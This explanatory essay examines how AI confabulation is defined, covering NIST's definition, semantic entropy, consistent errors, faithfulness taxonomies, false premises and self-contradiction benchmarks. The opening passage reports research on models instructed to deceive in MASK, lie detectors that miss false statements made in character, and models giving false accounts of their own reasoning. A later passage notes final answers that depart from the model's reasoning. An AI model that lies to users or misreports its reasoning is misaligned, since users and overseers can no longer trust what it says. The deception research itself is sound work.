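*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the possibility that a model instructed to deceive in MASK may treat the instructions as a request to play a deceptive character, without intending to make anyone believe a falsehood. When the researchers asked models how convincing the MASK scenarios were, the larger and newer ones generally called most of them quite unconvincing. If a model treats a scenario as pretence, its false statement is closer to fiction than to lying, though a user who can't see the developer's instructions could still take the statement seriously.

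Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out silly examples and obvious role-play, but they relied on the scenarios to imply intention and did not test for it. They later asked GPT-4o, in prompts meant to take it out of character, whether it had lied, and its answers agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. This agreement doesn't settle whether the model was lying or playing a role, because an actor who steps out of a role will also admit that the lines were untrue. Models also sometimes give false accounts of their own reasoning.

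Role-play also makes belief harder to identify. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines models playing a character, such as a conspiracy theorist. A false statement made in character may conflict with what the model says as an ordinary assistant but agree with everything the character believes. The earlier detectors in the study, which look for signs of falsehood inside the model, failed to detect these statements, but a new one succeeded.

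A more basic objection is that language models may not believe anything. Shao holds that hallucinations arise without beliefs or any aim to communicate. Ren and colleagues accept that the question is open and that a system without beliefs cannot lie in their sense. They respond by defining belief in terms of behaviour, as the answer a model gives when nothing is pushing it to deceive, provided that the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France, for example, should also name Paris when someone asks for directions from the south of France to the capital. They also cite evidence that models store facts and use them across different prompts, and they found that larger models passed their consistency checks more often.

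These findings don't show that models have beliefs in the human sense, but telling a mistake from a lie may not require that in practice. In about a quarter of the MASK cases, the prompt contains the relevant facts, so testers can check the answer against them without asking what the model believes. If a model answers correctly under neutral conditions but falsely under pressure, teaching it more facts is unlikely to help.

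## Does a confabulation have to be arbitrary as well as false?

NIST counts a confident false answer as a confabulation however the system arrived at it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define the term more narrowly in their *Nature* paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They use it only for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that determines the software's random draws. In their example, a model given identical instructions to name the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

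The narrow definition depends partly on how an answer was produced, like the definitions under which Henry would still have been confabulating if he had happened to say "thirty years". Asking the same question again is an easy way to get evidence of how the answer was produced. But Farquhar and colleagues also require the answer to be false, so a lucky "KRAS G12C" is not a confabulation, even if it was as arbitrary as the wrong answer.

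Other researchers also use the narrow sense. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, for example, describes confabulation as answering without enough knowledge, which produces arbitrary or mutually inconsistent answers.

### Why consistent errors are separate

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. It may have learned a common misconception from its training text, it may reason badly in a systematic way, or it may "lie" because training rewarded lying. Farquhar and colleagues don't count any of these as confabulation. They argue that these errors look similar to confabulations but have different mechanisms, and that grouping them all under "hallucination" is unhelpful.

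Whether a false answer is arbitrary affects how it can be fixed. If a model is guessing, its answers will tend to vary, and the system around it can respond to that variation by declining to answer or looking the answer up. If the model has learned a misconception, its answers will be consistent, so the system won't detect the problem this way, and the developer may have to change the training.

### How semantic entropy works

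Farquhar and colleagues find arbitrary answers using semantic entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and semantic entropy applies it to the meanings of answers instead of their exact wording.

The software samples several answers to the same question, ten in most of the *Nature* experiments, and groups them by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A language model judges whether one answer entails another. The software compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, so ten answers need nine two-way comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ.

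Next, the software estimates the probability of each group. In the main version, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in the group, adjusted for length, and rescales the totals so that they sum to one. A simpler "discrete" version uses the group's share of the samples, so it works even when a company does not reveal its model's probabilities. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, uses this version. The last step is to compute

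H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the probability of a group and the sum runs over all the groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times who the mother of Afonso II of Portugal was, and the answers fall into four groups:

| Answer | Samples | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urraca of Castile | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| Dulce of Barcelona | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
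| Matilda of Savoy | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Teresa of León | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.280 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.28 nats. The maximum for ten samples is ln 10, or about 2.30, when no two answers agree. If all ten answers name Urraca, they form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is zero because ln 1 is zero. It would also be zero if all ten named Dulce, the correct answer. Ten confident answers of "Urraca" are confabulations under NIST's definition but not under the narrow one.

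Grouping matters because a model can word the same answer in many ways. If the ten answers all named Urraca but were worded differently, a program that counted each wording as a separate answer would calculate 2.30 nats, the same as for ten different women.

Semantic entropy gives each question a single score, so the three correct answers in the table have the same 1.28 nats as the seven wrong ones. A question with many right answers, such as "Name a city in France", could score close to the maximum even if every answer were correct. Semantic entropy therefore tests only whether answers are arbitrary, and someone still has to check whether they are false.

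### The 2024 experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open 2023 models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They used 400 questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school maths problems. They left out the background passages that come with some questions because the models made too few errors to study when given them.

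For each question, they also generated one low-temperature answer as the model's best attempt and used GPT-4 to judge whether it matched the reference answer. They then checked how well the entropy of the other ten answers predicted errors. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

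Semantic entropy scored an average of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning. A method called P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether the best one is true, scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687, and it did worse on questions from a dataset it wasn't trained on.

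In one example from the study, LLaMA 2 gave STARD10, a protein that transports lipids, a different function in each sample, including regulating cell movement and inhibiting an enzyme. Semantic entropy correctly flagged the question. It wrongly flagged a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, because two samples gave the date as 1 October 1998 and one gave only 1998, and the software put the two answers in separate groups.

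The researchers also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 minor public figures, which yielded 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer, then answered each question three more times. Resampling whole sentences would not have worked, because the model might mention someone's family in one sample and their job in the next. The score for a claim was the average entropy over its six questions. This method beat both P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, but it took 18 extra answers per claim.

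These experiments measured how well semantic entropy predicts errors of any kind, including consistent ones, which it cannot detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard the scores as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. They also infer from the method's success that confabulations were a large share of the models' errors. That inference is reasonable for those models, but Farquhar and colleagues did not count arbitrary and consistent errors separately.

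### Cost and newer models

OATML (2024), an Oxford research group, estimated in a blog post that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computing as a plain answer, even though about five samples are usually enough. In a University of Oxford announcement, Yarin Gal, senior author of the semantic entropy paper, called this "a small price to pay" where reliability matters.

Later comparisons make semantic entropy look less worth the computation it requires. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) tested it on LLaMA-3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. It scored about 0.80 and 0.81 on trivia, close to the 2024 average, but only 0.70 and 0.74 on maths problems and 0.68 on biographies with both models. GPT-4o-mini's own stated confidence took far less computation and scored slightly higher on trivia, at 0.84, though lower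 on maths, at 0.65.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detection methods, reports even weaker results. On question answering, semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66 with four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Perplexity, which needs only the token probabilities of a single answer, did better with all four. The benchmark used five samples per question, and some of its questions were multiple-choice or came with a passage, so the test was quite different from the one in *Nature*.

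*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several shortcuts that take less computation. One is the semantic entropy probe, a small classifier that estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal state, without repeated sampling at the time of use. In OpenHalDet, the probe scored 0.81 on question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, while semantic entropy itself scored 0.63. Such a large lead is odd for an estimate of semantic entropy, and may mean that five samples gave a noisy measurement. All the models in these comparisons are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of how the method would do on the strongest current systems.

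### Errors that repeat

Consistent errors are a bigger problem for semantic entropy than the computation it requires. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which a model produces five wrong answers with the same meaning. The entropy is zero, so the method classifies the answer as reliable. Entropy depends on how likely the model is to give each answer, which can differ greatly from how likely that answer is to be true.

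Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors systematically. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples and the model's most likely answer all had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The scores were low partly because Tan and colleagues had selected these errors for their lack of variation. More tellingly, every other type of method they tried also did worse on them, including classifiers that read the model's internal state.

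They also compared nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If this pattern continues, the narrow definition will cover a shrinking share of models' errors.

Some consistent errors may well be inventions that a particular model happens to repeat, rather than popular misconceptions. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent one. If most of these errors were popular misconceptions, two models trained on large amounts of public text should share more of them. Llama's larger size may account for some of the difference, and Tan and colleagues say the causes need more study.

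Invented citations can also fail the test for arbitrariness. Mason and Anand (2026) found in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that models generated fabricated citations with higher confidence than real ones. They measured the probabilities of tokens, not of meanings, but an answer whose tokens all have high probabilities will be much the same each time the model is sampled.

Whether an answer varies also depends on what is already in the context. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared the first fabrication in a run with those immediately after it, using long answers from four Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later fabrications, although there were nearly four times as many of them. Once a model has written one false claim, the next may follow predictably from it. The Harold Coward exchange may have worked like this. Asked the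 original question in ten new conversations, ChatGPT might have invented ten different books. But once the title *Dynamic Canonicity* was in the conversation, ChatGPT's later replies consistently insisted that the book was real.

Whether an answer varies also depends on the temperature setting. If a model's answer depends on one token, and the likelier of two candidates has a probability of 80%, the chance that ten samples all give that answer is about 11%. Halving the temperature raises it to about 55%. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), a study of models that hallucinate with certainty even though they have the knowledge to answer correctly, found more such cases in Mistral models at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. At the lowest setting, the choice of token is no longer random, so no answer would vary with the random seed. By the narrow definition, a developer could then eliminate confabulation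 without correcting any false answers.

### Gains and losses

The main advantage of the narrow definition is that one of its two conditions, arbitrariness, can be tested without knowing the correct answer. A reader who doesn't know what STARD10 does can still notice that a model has given it three different functions. This is useful for new questions and obscure subjects, where there may be no reference answer and readers are least likely to spot an error.

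The narrow definition also matches ordinary usage better in some cases. It excludes the error of naming a minister who has since resigned, provided the model gives the same name every time. Kang and colleagues point out that uncertainty scores cannot reveal this kind of error, but under this definition, missing it is not a failure to detect a confabulation. The definition fits ordinary usage less well for arithmetic. If a model sometimes gives 17 × 24 as 398 and sometimes as 408, the wrong answers are false and arbitrary, so they still count as confabulations.

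The main drawback of requiring arbitrariness is that the distinction makes little difference to users, who see only one answer. Someone who reads that Urraca was the mother of Afonso II is equally misled whether or not the model would have said Dulce on another try. A consistent error may do more harm, because a careful user who asks again will get the same reply and trust it more. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the most dangerous failures are those in which a system is "confident and systematic", and that his method would not catch consistent mistakes.

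NIST was therefore right to leave arbitrariness out of its definition, because it was listing risks to the public. The narrow definition suits engineers better, because they need to know which errors more sampling can expose. An organisation that relied on semantic entropy alone would pass a model that named Urraca every time. It would find the error only by checking the answer against a record of the Portuguese royal family.

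## When does an answer that departs from the prompt count?

The second part of NIST's definition covers answers that depart from the user's instruction or from the material the user supplied. If a user asks for a 100-word summary of an article and the model writes 200 words, it has departed from the instruction. If it writes 100 words but gets someone's name wrong, as in the summary that changed Hill to Lucas, it has misreported its source.

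A wrong name in a summary will probably mislead anyone who hasn't read the article. But when a model writes 200 words instead of the requested 100, anyone can discover the error by counting, and the length misleads only if the model adds something like "Here is your 100-word summary".

Zhang and colleagues call both failures input-conflicting hallucination. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives departures from instructions their own category but still counts them as hallucination. Liu and colleagues reserve the word for errors that come from a wrong picture of the world. If a system has the facts right but ignores its goal, they call that a failure to follow instructions, which they treat as a separate fault. This is closer to ordinary usage, since people wouldn't normally say that a barista who served a large coffee instead of a small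 one was hallucinating.

### The HAD taxonomy

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, a paper on software that detects hallucinations, count both failures but keep them apart. Their taxonomy has three levels, with two broad kinds of hallucination, five narrower ones and eleven specific types:

| Broad kind | Narrower kind | Specific types |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Instruction inconsistency | Wrong type of task; broken requirement |
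| Faithfulness | Input context inconsistency | Contradiction of the input; baseless information; omission |
| Faithfulness | Internal inconsistency | Self-contradiction; incoherent structure |
| Factuality | Fact contradiction | Error in a single fact; error in combining or interpreting facts |
| Factuality | Fact fabrication | Invented entity; invented claim about a real entity |

The first two rows correspond to NIST's phrase about prompts and other input. In one example of instruction inconsistency, a user asks for the sum of a list of numbers and the model does the wrong type of task, removing the duplicates instead. A broken requirement, such as the wrong length, format or tone, is a smaller departure.

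Xu and colleagues illustrate errors about the input with a request to correct the grammar and spelling of "The dog barked loudley at it's foe." One answer fixes the mistakes but adds baseless information, saying that the foe was a squirrel on a nearby branch. Another omits the foe and gives only "The dog barked loudly".

The squirrel is an error only because the user asked for corrections. If the user had asked the model to continue the story, the same words would have been fine. Xu and colleagues therefore count baseless information only in tasks that require the model to stick to the source. So a checker has to read the instruction to judge how well an answer uses the source material, even though the two are different things.

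The same applies to omissions, since every summary leaves something out. Xu and colleagues count an omission only when the task requires a complete account of the input. Zhang and colleagues don't count incompleteness, but some omissions arguably should count. If a summary of a patient's records leaves out a serious allergy, every sentence in it may be true, but a doctor could conclude that the patient has no allergies.

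Xu and colleagues trained their detector on about 90,000 examples, most of them made by having GPT-4o insert an error into a correct answer. The detector receives the instruction and the material as one input because people often don't separate them in their prompts. On a test set of 2,248 answers, half of them containing errors, it correctly labelled 106 of the 127 baseless additions but only 45 of the 102 broken requirements. The training data contained about twice as many examples of baseless information as of broken requirements, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a tool that is good at detecting one of these failures may not be good at detecting the other.

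### Requests with several conditions

Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, extend the word "hallucination" further than most. They use "intent hallucination" for any answer that leaves out or misreads part of a request, even if everything in the answer is true. Their benchmark, FAITHQA, contains 20,068 prompts. In 5,000 of these, the user asks for a list of facts, a story or a poem that meets several conditions. In one, for example, the user asks for a four-stanza poem with exactly seven words in every line.

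To score an answer, GPT-4o splits the request into separate conditions, sorts them by importance and decides which ones the answer meets. The score is

10 × (total weight of the conditions met) / (total weight of all conditions)

If a request has two conditions with a weight of 3 and one with a weight of 1, an answer that misses only the last one scores 10 × 6/7, or about 8.6 out of 10. In a check on 1,000 answers, these scores were much closer to human ratings (a mean squared error of 0.50) than scores from asking a model how well each answer addressed the request (4.72).

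Hao and colleagues tested seven models from 2024, using 150 prompts for each category and level of difficulty. On factual lists, the share of perfect answers ranged from 20% for Mistral 7B to 57% for Llama 3 70B, with GPT-4o at 49%. Stories were harder, and no model got more than 38% of them fully right. Hao and colleagues report that performance consistently fell as users added conditions, but in their detailed results for factual lists, the share of perfect answers fell in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and topic and rose in the other five.

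The experiment also gives some idea of how often an answer departs from the prompt without being false. Between 30% and 64% of GPT-4o's imperfect lists were factually accurate, depending on the topic and difficulty. Across all the models, the range was 14% to 98%. A definition that required the answer to be false would therefore leave out many of these failures.

Hao and colleagues conclude that fact-checking becomes less useful as models grow, but their figures support the opposite conclusion. Accurate answers made up a smaller share of GPT-4o's failures than of GPT-4o mini's, and a smaller share of Llama 3 70B's than of the 8B version's. A fact-checker should therefore catch a higher proportion of the larger models' failures.

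Hao and colleagues' main example also suggests that some of the "accurate" answers were not accurate. A user asks for three European explorers from Spain who have circumnavigated the globe. GPT-4o lists Ferdinand Magellan, noting that he came from Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. Hao and colleagues describe this as true but unresponsive, because it ignores the condition about Spain. But listing Magellan also implies that he circumnavigated the globe, when in fact he died in the Philippines partway through the voyage.

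When a prompt asks a question, an answer that ignores one of its conditions will often be false, and NIST's definition already covers false answers. The definition's wording about prompts matters mostly when the user specifies length, format or style, and "confabulation" seems least natural in those cases.

### Contradictions and additions

The standard way to classify errors about source material comes from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They had four systems summarise each of 500 BBC articles in a single sentence, and included the introductory sentence a journalist had written for each article as a fifth summary. Three trained annotators then marked any words in the 2,500 summaries that the article didn't support.

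One of the articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A system described his likely rival, Sadiq Khan, as a "former London mayor". Both Khan and the office of mayor appear in the article, but the system combined them wrongly. Maynez and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination, because it misuses information from the article. Another system changed Goldsmith's first name to Nigel. This is an extrinsic hallucination, because it adds information that did not come from the article.

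Later researchers usually call an error intrinsic only if it contradicts the source. This mostly gives the same result as the earlier definition, but not always. For example, Maynez and colleagues object that the article doesn't confirm that Khan was a former mayor, which is weaker than saying that the article rules this out, so the error could be extrinsic under the later definition.

Cossio uses "extrinsic" in yet another sense, for content inconsistent with the training data or with reality. An extrinsic hallucination in the 2020 sense can be true, so a figure for "extrinsic hallucinations" means little unless the reader knows which definition the researchers used.

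A correct addition appears in the same set of summaries. The journalist wrote that the mayoral election would take place in 2016. The article didn't give the year, so the annotators' rules made "2016" an extrinsic hallucination, although it was right. Such additions were common in the journalists' work:

| Writer | Any hallucination | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four systems | 73.1–79.3% | 16.9–19.9% | 63.3–71.5% |
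| Journalists | 76.9% | 7.4% | 73.1% |

Each percentage is the share of summaries with at least one word that all three annotators marked. By this standard the journalists hallucinated about as often as the machines, though they were writing introductions and weren't trying to use only facts repeated later in the article.

Maynez and colleagues found that more than 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were false, but they assumed that the journalists' additions were correct without checking them. The best system, which was trained on a large body of general text before it was trained to summarise, produced the most true additions. Its summaries were unfaithful to the article but correct in 7.8% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the system with the fewest. Current models are trained on far more text, so more of their additions are presumably true.

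Maynez and colleagues accept additions that improve a summary, provided they are true given the document and background knowledge. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about this. Whether an addition is acceptable probably depends on the summary's purpose. A newspaper reader would be glad to know the year of the election, but a lawyer who asks for a summary of a witness statement needs to know what the witness said, and adding a true fact from elsewhere could do harm.

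### When the source is wrong

The article didn't mention the year 2016, but it didn't contradict it either. If a source contains an error, a model can't agree with both the source and the facts. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. They expect that a researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who studies factual questions might not, because it is true.

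To settle such cases, Liu and colleagues ask anyone who tests a system to state a "conflict policy", a rule about which source takes priority when sources disagree. The reply about Holmes is a hallucination if the passage takes priority, but not if real-world facts do. They admit that the choice of rule may be subjective, but argue that every test already relies on one, even if the researchers haven't written it down.

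FaithEval, a benchmark that Ming and colleagues published in 2024, gives priority to the document. *HalluLens* (2025), a paper on hallucination benchmarks, explains that the model receives a long passage, made up of one or more documents, and must use it to answer a question. Some passages contradict widely accepted facts, so the answer that counts as correct may be false. The task is hard partly because developers train models both to be accurate about the world and to follow users' instructions, and here the two aims conflict.

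Other FaithEval passages don't contain the answer. Models often gave confident wrong answers to these questions when they should have acknowledged that they didn't know. *HalluLens* reports that performance dropped by 13.6% to 68.4% as a result, depending on the chat model. These figures reflect how models handle missing information, so they don't show how often models follow a false document over what they learned in training.

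A high score on the contradictory passages also doesn't clearly show that a model is reliable. A model that always follows the document will score well, but it will also repeat any error in a document that a user supplies by mistake.

Under a literal reading of NIST's wording, both a correct answer and an incorrect one can be confabulations when the prompt contains an error. Suppose a user supplies a document that gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 50°C, then asks for the boiling point. If the model confidently answers "50°C", the answer is false and may mislead the user. If it answers "100°C", the answer diverges from the input. The model can avoid both problems by saying that the document gives 50°C but the correct figure is 100°C.

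### False premises

The error can also be in the user's question. Suppose someone asks what Urraca of Castile taught her son, Afonso II of Portugal. Urraca was his wife, so a helpful model would depart from the prompt by correcting the mistake. A model that accepted the premise and invented some lessons would stay faithful to the prompt but mislead the user.

Liu and colleagues discuss two cases in which they count going along with the prompt as hallucination. In the first, a user states that Freedonia lies on the east coast, above New York, and asks for its capital. The system has retrieved a document describing Freedonia as a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, with no real capital, but it answers "Freedstadt". Liu and colleagues give the document priority over the user's claim, so they count the answer as a hallucination.

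In the second case, a user tells an AI agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The form has only two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", but the agent tries to click "Submit" anyway. It is doing what the user asked, but its action implies that the button exists. Liu and colleagues apply the rule that instructions cannot override reality.

Hao and colleagues tested false premises on a larger scale with the remaining 15,068 prompts in FAITHQA. Each prompt refers to several texts, one of which the researchers removed. For example, the task might be to explain how Article 1 contradicts Article 2 but supports Article 3, when Article 1 is missing. The model should request the missing text or decline the task.

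The seven models rarely did this well, giving perfect responses in 4% to 29% of cases, depending on the model and task. When the task was to judge how well a response answered a query in light of an article, GPT-4o gave perfect responses in 9% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 29%. When it was to summarise and compare three articles, the figures were 6% and 9%. Mistral 7B, the worst at meeting several conditions at once, had the highest share of perfect responses on both tasks involving three articles, so being good at following instructions evidently didn't help much when the instructions were based on a mistake.

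The models handled the missing article in different ways. Some invented one. Others changed the task without saying so, for example by judging how well a response summarised an article when the user had asked how well it answered a query. In some cases, the model labelled its invented article as hypothetical before continuing. The user might still find this unhelpful, but the model hadn't presented the invention as real.

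These results are less reliable than those for requests with several conditions. The comparison with human ratings included no prompts with missing text, and GPT-4o scored all the answers, including its own. Hao and colleagues also tested no reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, so the figures may not apply well to the systems people use in late 2026.

### How to read NIST's wording

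Read literally, NIST's definition would count "I can't compare these articles because one is missing" as a confabulation, since the user asked for a comparison and didn't get one. NIST can hardly have meant this, because its section on confabulation describes the danger as people believing false content and then acting on it or spreading it. Telling the user that an article is missing makes that less likely.

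One solution is to apply the conditions from NIST's short definition to every case, so that a confabulation must be false and capable of misleading someone. Corrections would then not count, because they are true. A summary with the wrong name would still count, even if the article is fiction, because it misreports the article. The 200-word summary would not count, and adding "2016" would count only if the model presented the year as coming from the article.

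A drawback of this solution is that it may also exclude the summary that leaves out a patient's allergy. Nothing in that summary is false, but a doctor could easily draw a false conclusion from it. A reading based on NIST's purpose would include the summary, since the danger is the same as if the model had written "no known allergies". But that reading would require judging what readers are likely to infer, which is harder to check than whether a sentence is true.

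A better test for this part of the definition is whether the output misrepresents the input. The reply that Urraca was Afonso's wife passes because it openly corrects the user's assumption. The summary that leaves out the allergy fails if the user asked for a complete account of the patient's medical risks. A summary that silently replaces a wrong figure in an article with the right one also fails, because it would mislead readers about what the journalist wrote. The model could avoid this by mentioning the change.

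This test is narrower than NIST's wording because it leaves out answers that only break rules about length, format or style. Organisations should still check for these, but they can record them as failures to follow instructions.

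## When does an answer that contradicts itself count?

The third part of NIST's definition covers outputs that contradict something the system has already written "in the same context". A reader can find this kind of error without looking anything up. If an answer names Urraca as the mother of Afonso II in one paragraph and Dulce in the next, at least one statement is false.

The contradiction doesn't show which statement is wrong, and sometimes both are. An answer that names Urraca as his mother in one place and Matilda in another is wrong both times, although "Urraca was his mother" and "Urraca was not his mother" can't both be false. Consistency doesn't show that an answer is true either, since a model that names Urraca every time is consistent but wrong. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), a paper on making models more consistent, treats agreement with reality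 as a separate goal and offers no effective method for achieving both.

### Where the conflict can occur

The contradictory statements may be in a single answer, like the one that began with Adam Silver and ended with David Stern, or in separate replies, as when a chatbot's fifth reply conflicts with its second. NIST's wording covers both because the context includes the conversation so far. If a conversation grows too long, the software may drop the oldest replies from the context, and NIST's wording would then not cover a conflict with one of them. But the user can still scroll up and read the old reply, so there is little reason to treat this conflict differently.

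Xu and colleagues' detector noticeably confused contradictions within an output with contradictions of the input. In a conversation, the two overlap because the model's first reply is part of the input for its second.

Conflicts between separate runs, which semantic entropy measures, aren't self-contradictions in NIST's sense, because neither answer was in the context when the model wrote the other. Ahn and Yin (2025) describe a variant in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*. Given a list of candidate answers, a model often gives incompatible replies when asked separately which are correct and which are incorrect.

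A model's final answer can also conflict with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. NIST's wording, read literally, covers this because the reasoning is in the context. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) describes a test in which a judge model compares the result of the reasoning with the final output. The output can fairly be compared only with the reasoning's conclusion, because models often try ideas and reject them along the way. When the answer departs from that conclusion, as in Claude Mythos 5.1's false claims about the moon landing, "lying" or "acting" may describe this better than "confabulation".

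### Mündler and colleagues' experiment

*Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) is probably the first systematic study of self-contradiction in chatbots. Four models each wrote three descriptions of each of 30 subjects from Wikipedia, 360 in total. The subjects included Homer Simpson and relations between Brazil and Angola.

The researchers then tried to make the model contradict each sentence it had written. In one example, ChatGPT had written that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955 in the United States. A small program reduced this sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, and the researchers removed the object, leaving "He; was born; _". They gave ChatGPT only the description before this sentence and asked it to write the next sentence by filling the gap. It wrote "He was born in 1960." Freeman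 was born in 1957, so both sentences were wrong.

The gap keeps the new sentence on the same topic without determining its content. With the gap, the researchers found conflicts for 17.7% of sentences. When they asked ChatGPT only to continue the description, the new sentence was often about something else, and the figure was 5.1%. When they asked it to rephrase the original sentence, the figure was 0.2%.

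A language model detected contradictions automatically by explaining whether the two sentences in a pair conflicted and then answering yes or no. When ChatGPT checked its own sentences, 84% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions, and it found 83% of the contradictions. The main results don't depend on this detector, because two people also checked each pair independently and then discussed their disagreements.

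| Model | Sentences with a conflict | Conflicts that online text could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| ChatGPT | 17.7% | 35.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 19.0% | 30.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.9% | 20.5% |

For the last column, the annotators searched Wikipedia, sometimes in other languages, and then the rest of the web. Software that checks claims against retrieved text could not have resolved about a third of ChatGPT's conflicts, but comparing the two conflicting sentences at least shows that something is wrong.

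Mündler and colleagues report that in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false. That figure is probably too high, because they labelled a sentence "non-factual" whenever they found no text to support it, and some unsupported sentences may be true.

They also had a model remove the contradictions it detected by deleting the conflicting detail, which left "William T. Freeman was born in the United States." The model doesn't need to identify which sentence is right, but it can delete correct information. For example, ChatGPT first called the PlayStation 4 the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles and then, correctly, the fourth. The revised text gave only its release year.

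Mündler and colleagues define self-contradiction as two conflicting sentences "within the same context", which is almost NIST's phrase. But they mean that the model wrote both sentences as continuations of the same text. The second sentence never appears in the description, so someone reading about Freeman would see only one date of birth. The researchers left conflicts between different parts of a text to future work.

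The 17.7% therefore roughly measures how often separate samples disagree, not how often ChatGPT contradicted something it had already written. Random sampling doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. With the temperature at zero for both sentences, changing the prompt was still enough to change the answer, and the detector flagged 17.4% of ChatGPT's sentences.

### Contradictions within one answer

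A more recent study gives a better idea of how often readers would see a contradiction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, gave 25 models 2,415 prompts about images. Each model answered them once in "thinking" mode, where it reasons before answering, and once without it. A judge model then looked for contradictions in the final answer, ignoring any separate reasoning. In one example, a user asks for the position of a white-haired person with glasses in a row of people. The response lists this person fourth but concludes that the answer is "the fifth".

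The strongest models rarely contradicted themselves. GPT-5.5 did so in 0.14% of answers with thinking and 0.75% without, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 0.44% and 1.18%. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, did so in 34.5% and 26.9%. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that tend to produce badly written answers, so the rates in ordinary use may be lower.

These figures are approximate. On a separate set of answers, human annotators marked only about 54% of the contradictions that the judge flagged. The judge also had instructions to record a contradiction within rambling, draft-like reasoning as a different fault.

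The study also suggests that training for accuracy doesn't automatically make a model consistent. When Wang and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-VL-4B only for correct answers, its accuracy without thinking rose from 45.7% to 48.1%, but its contradiction rate also rose slightly, from 13.0% to 13.8%.

### Contradictions across a conversation

Models have more trouble staying consistent over several turns. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 conversations. In one, a chatbot explains how to set up an e-reader and says the step after connecting to Wi-Fi is to register the device. Later the user says the e-reader is connected, so all that's left is to choose a book, "right?" Most of the leading models agreed, although the user still had to register the device.

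Six models from 2024 passed between 14% and 45% of these tests. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only conversations in which at least three of the six models had failed. Newer models do much better on the whole benchmark, which also tests memory, following instructions and editing. GPT 6.1 Sol scores 82% overall on Scale Labs' leaderboard. Self-coherence may have improved less than the other skills. Scale Labs called it "stubbornly difficult" in an earlier update, when the top overall score was about 66%.

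It is unclear whether longer conversations cause more contradictions. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found no visible trend in overall scores as the number of turns rose, but their conversations had at most ten turns. Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with recorded speech in *Audio MultiChallenge*. The pass rate for self-coherence fell from 33.3% in conversations with less audio to 20.0% in those with three to five minutes. Audio fills the context much faster than text, which may explain the difference.

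Both benchmarks use a prewritten start to the conversation, so the model may be contradicting a reply that another model wrote. This probably matters little, because the context presents the reply as the model's own.

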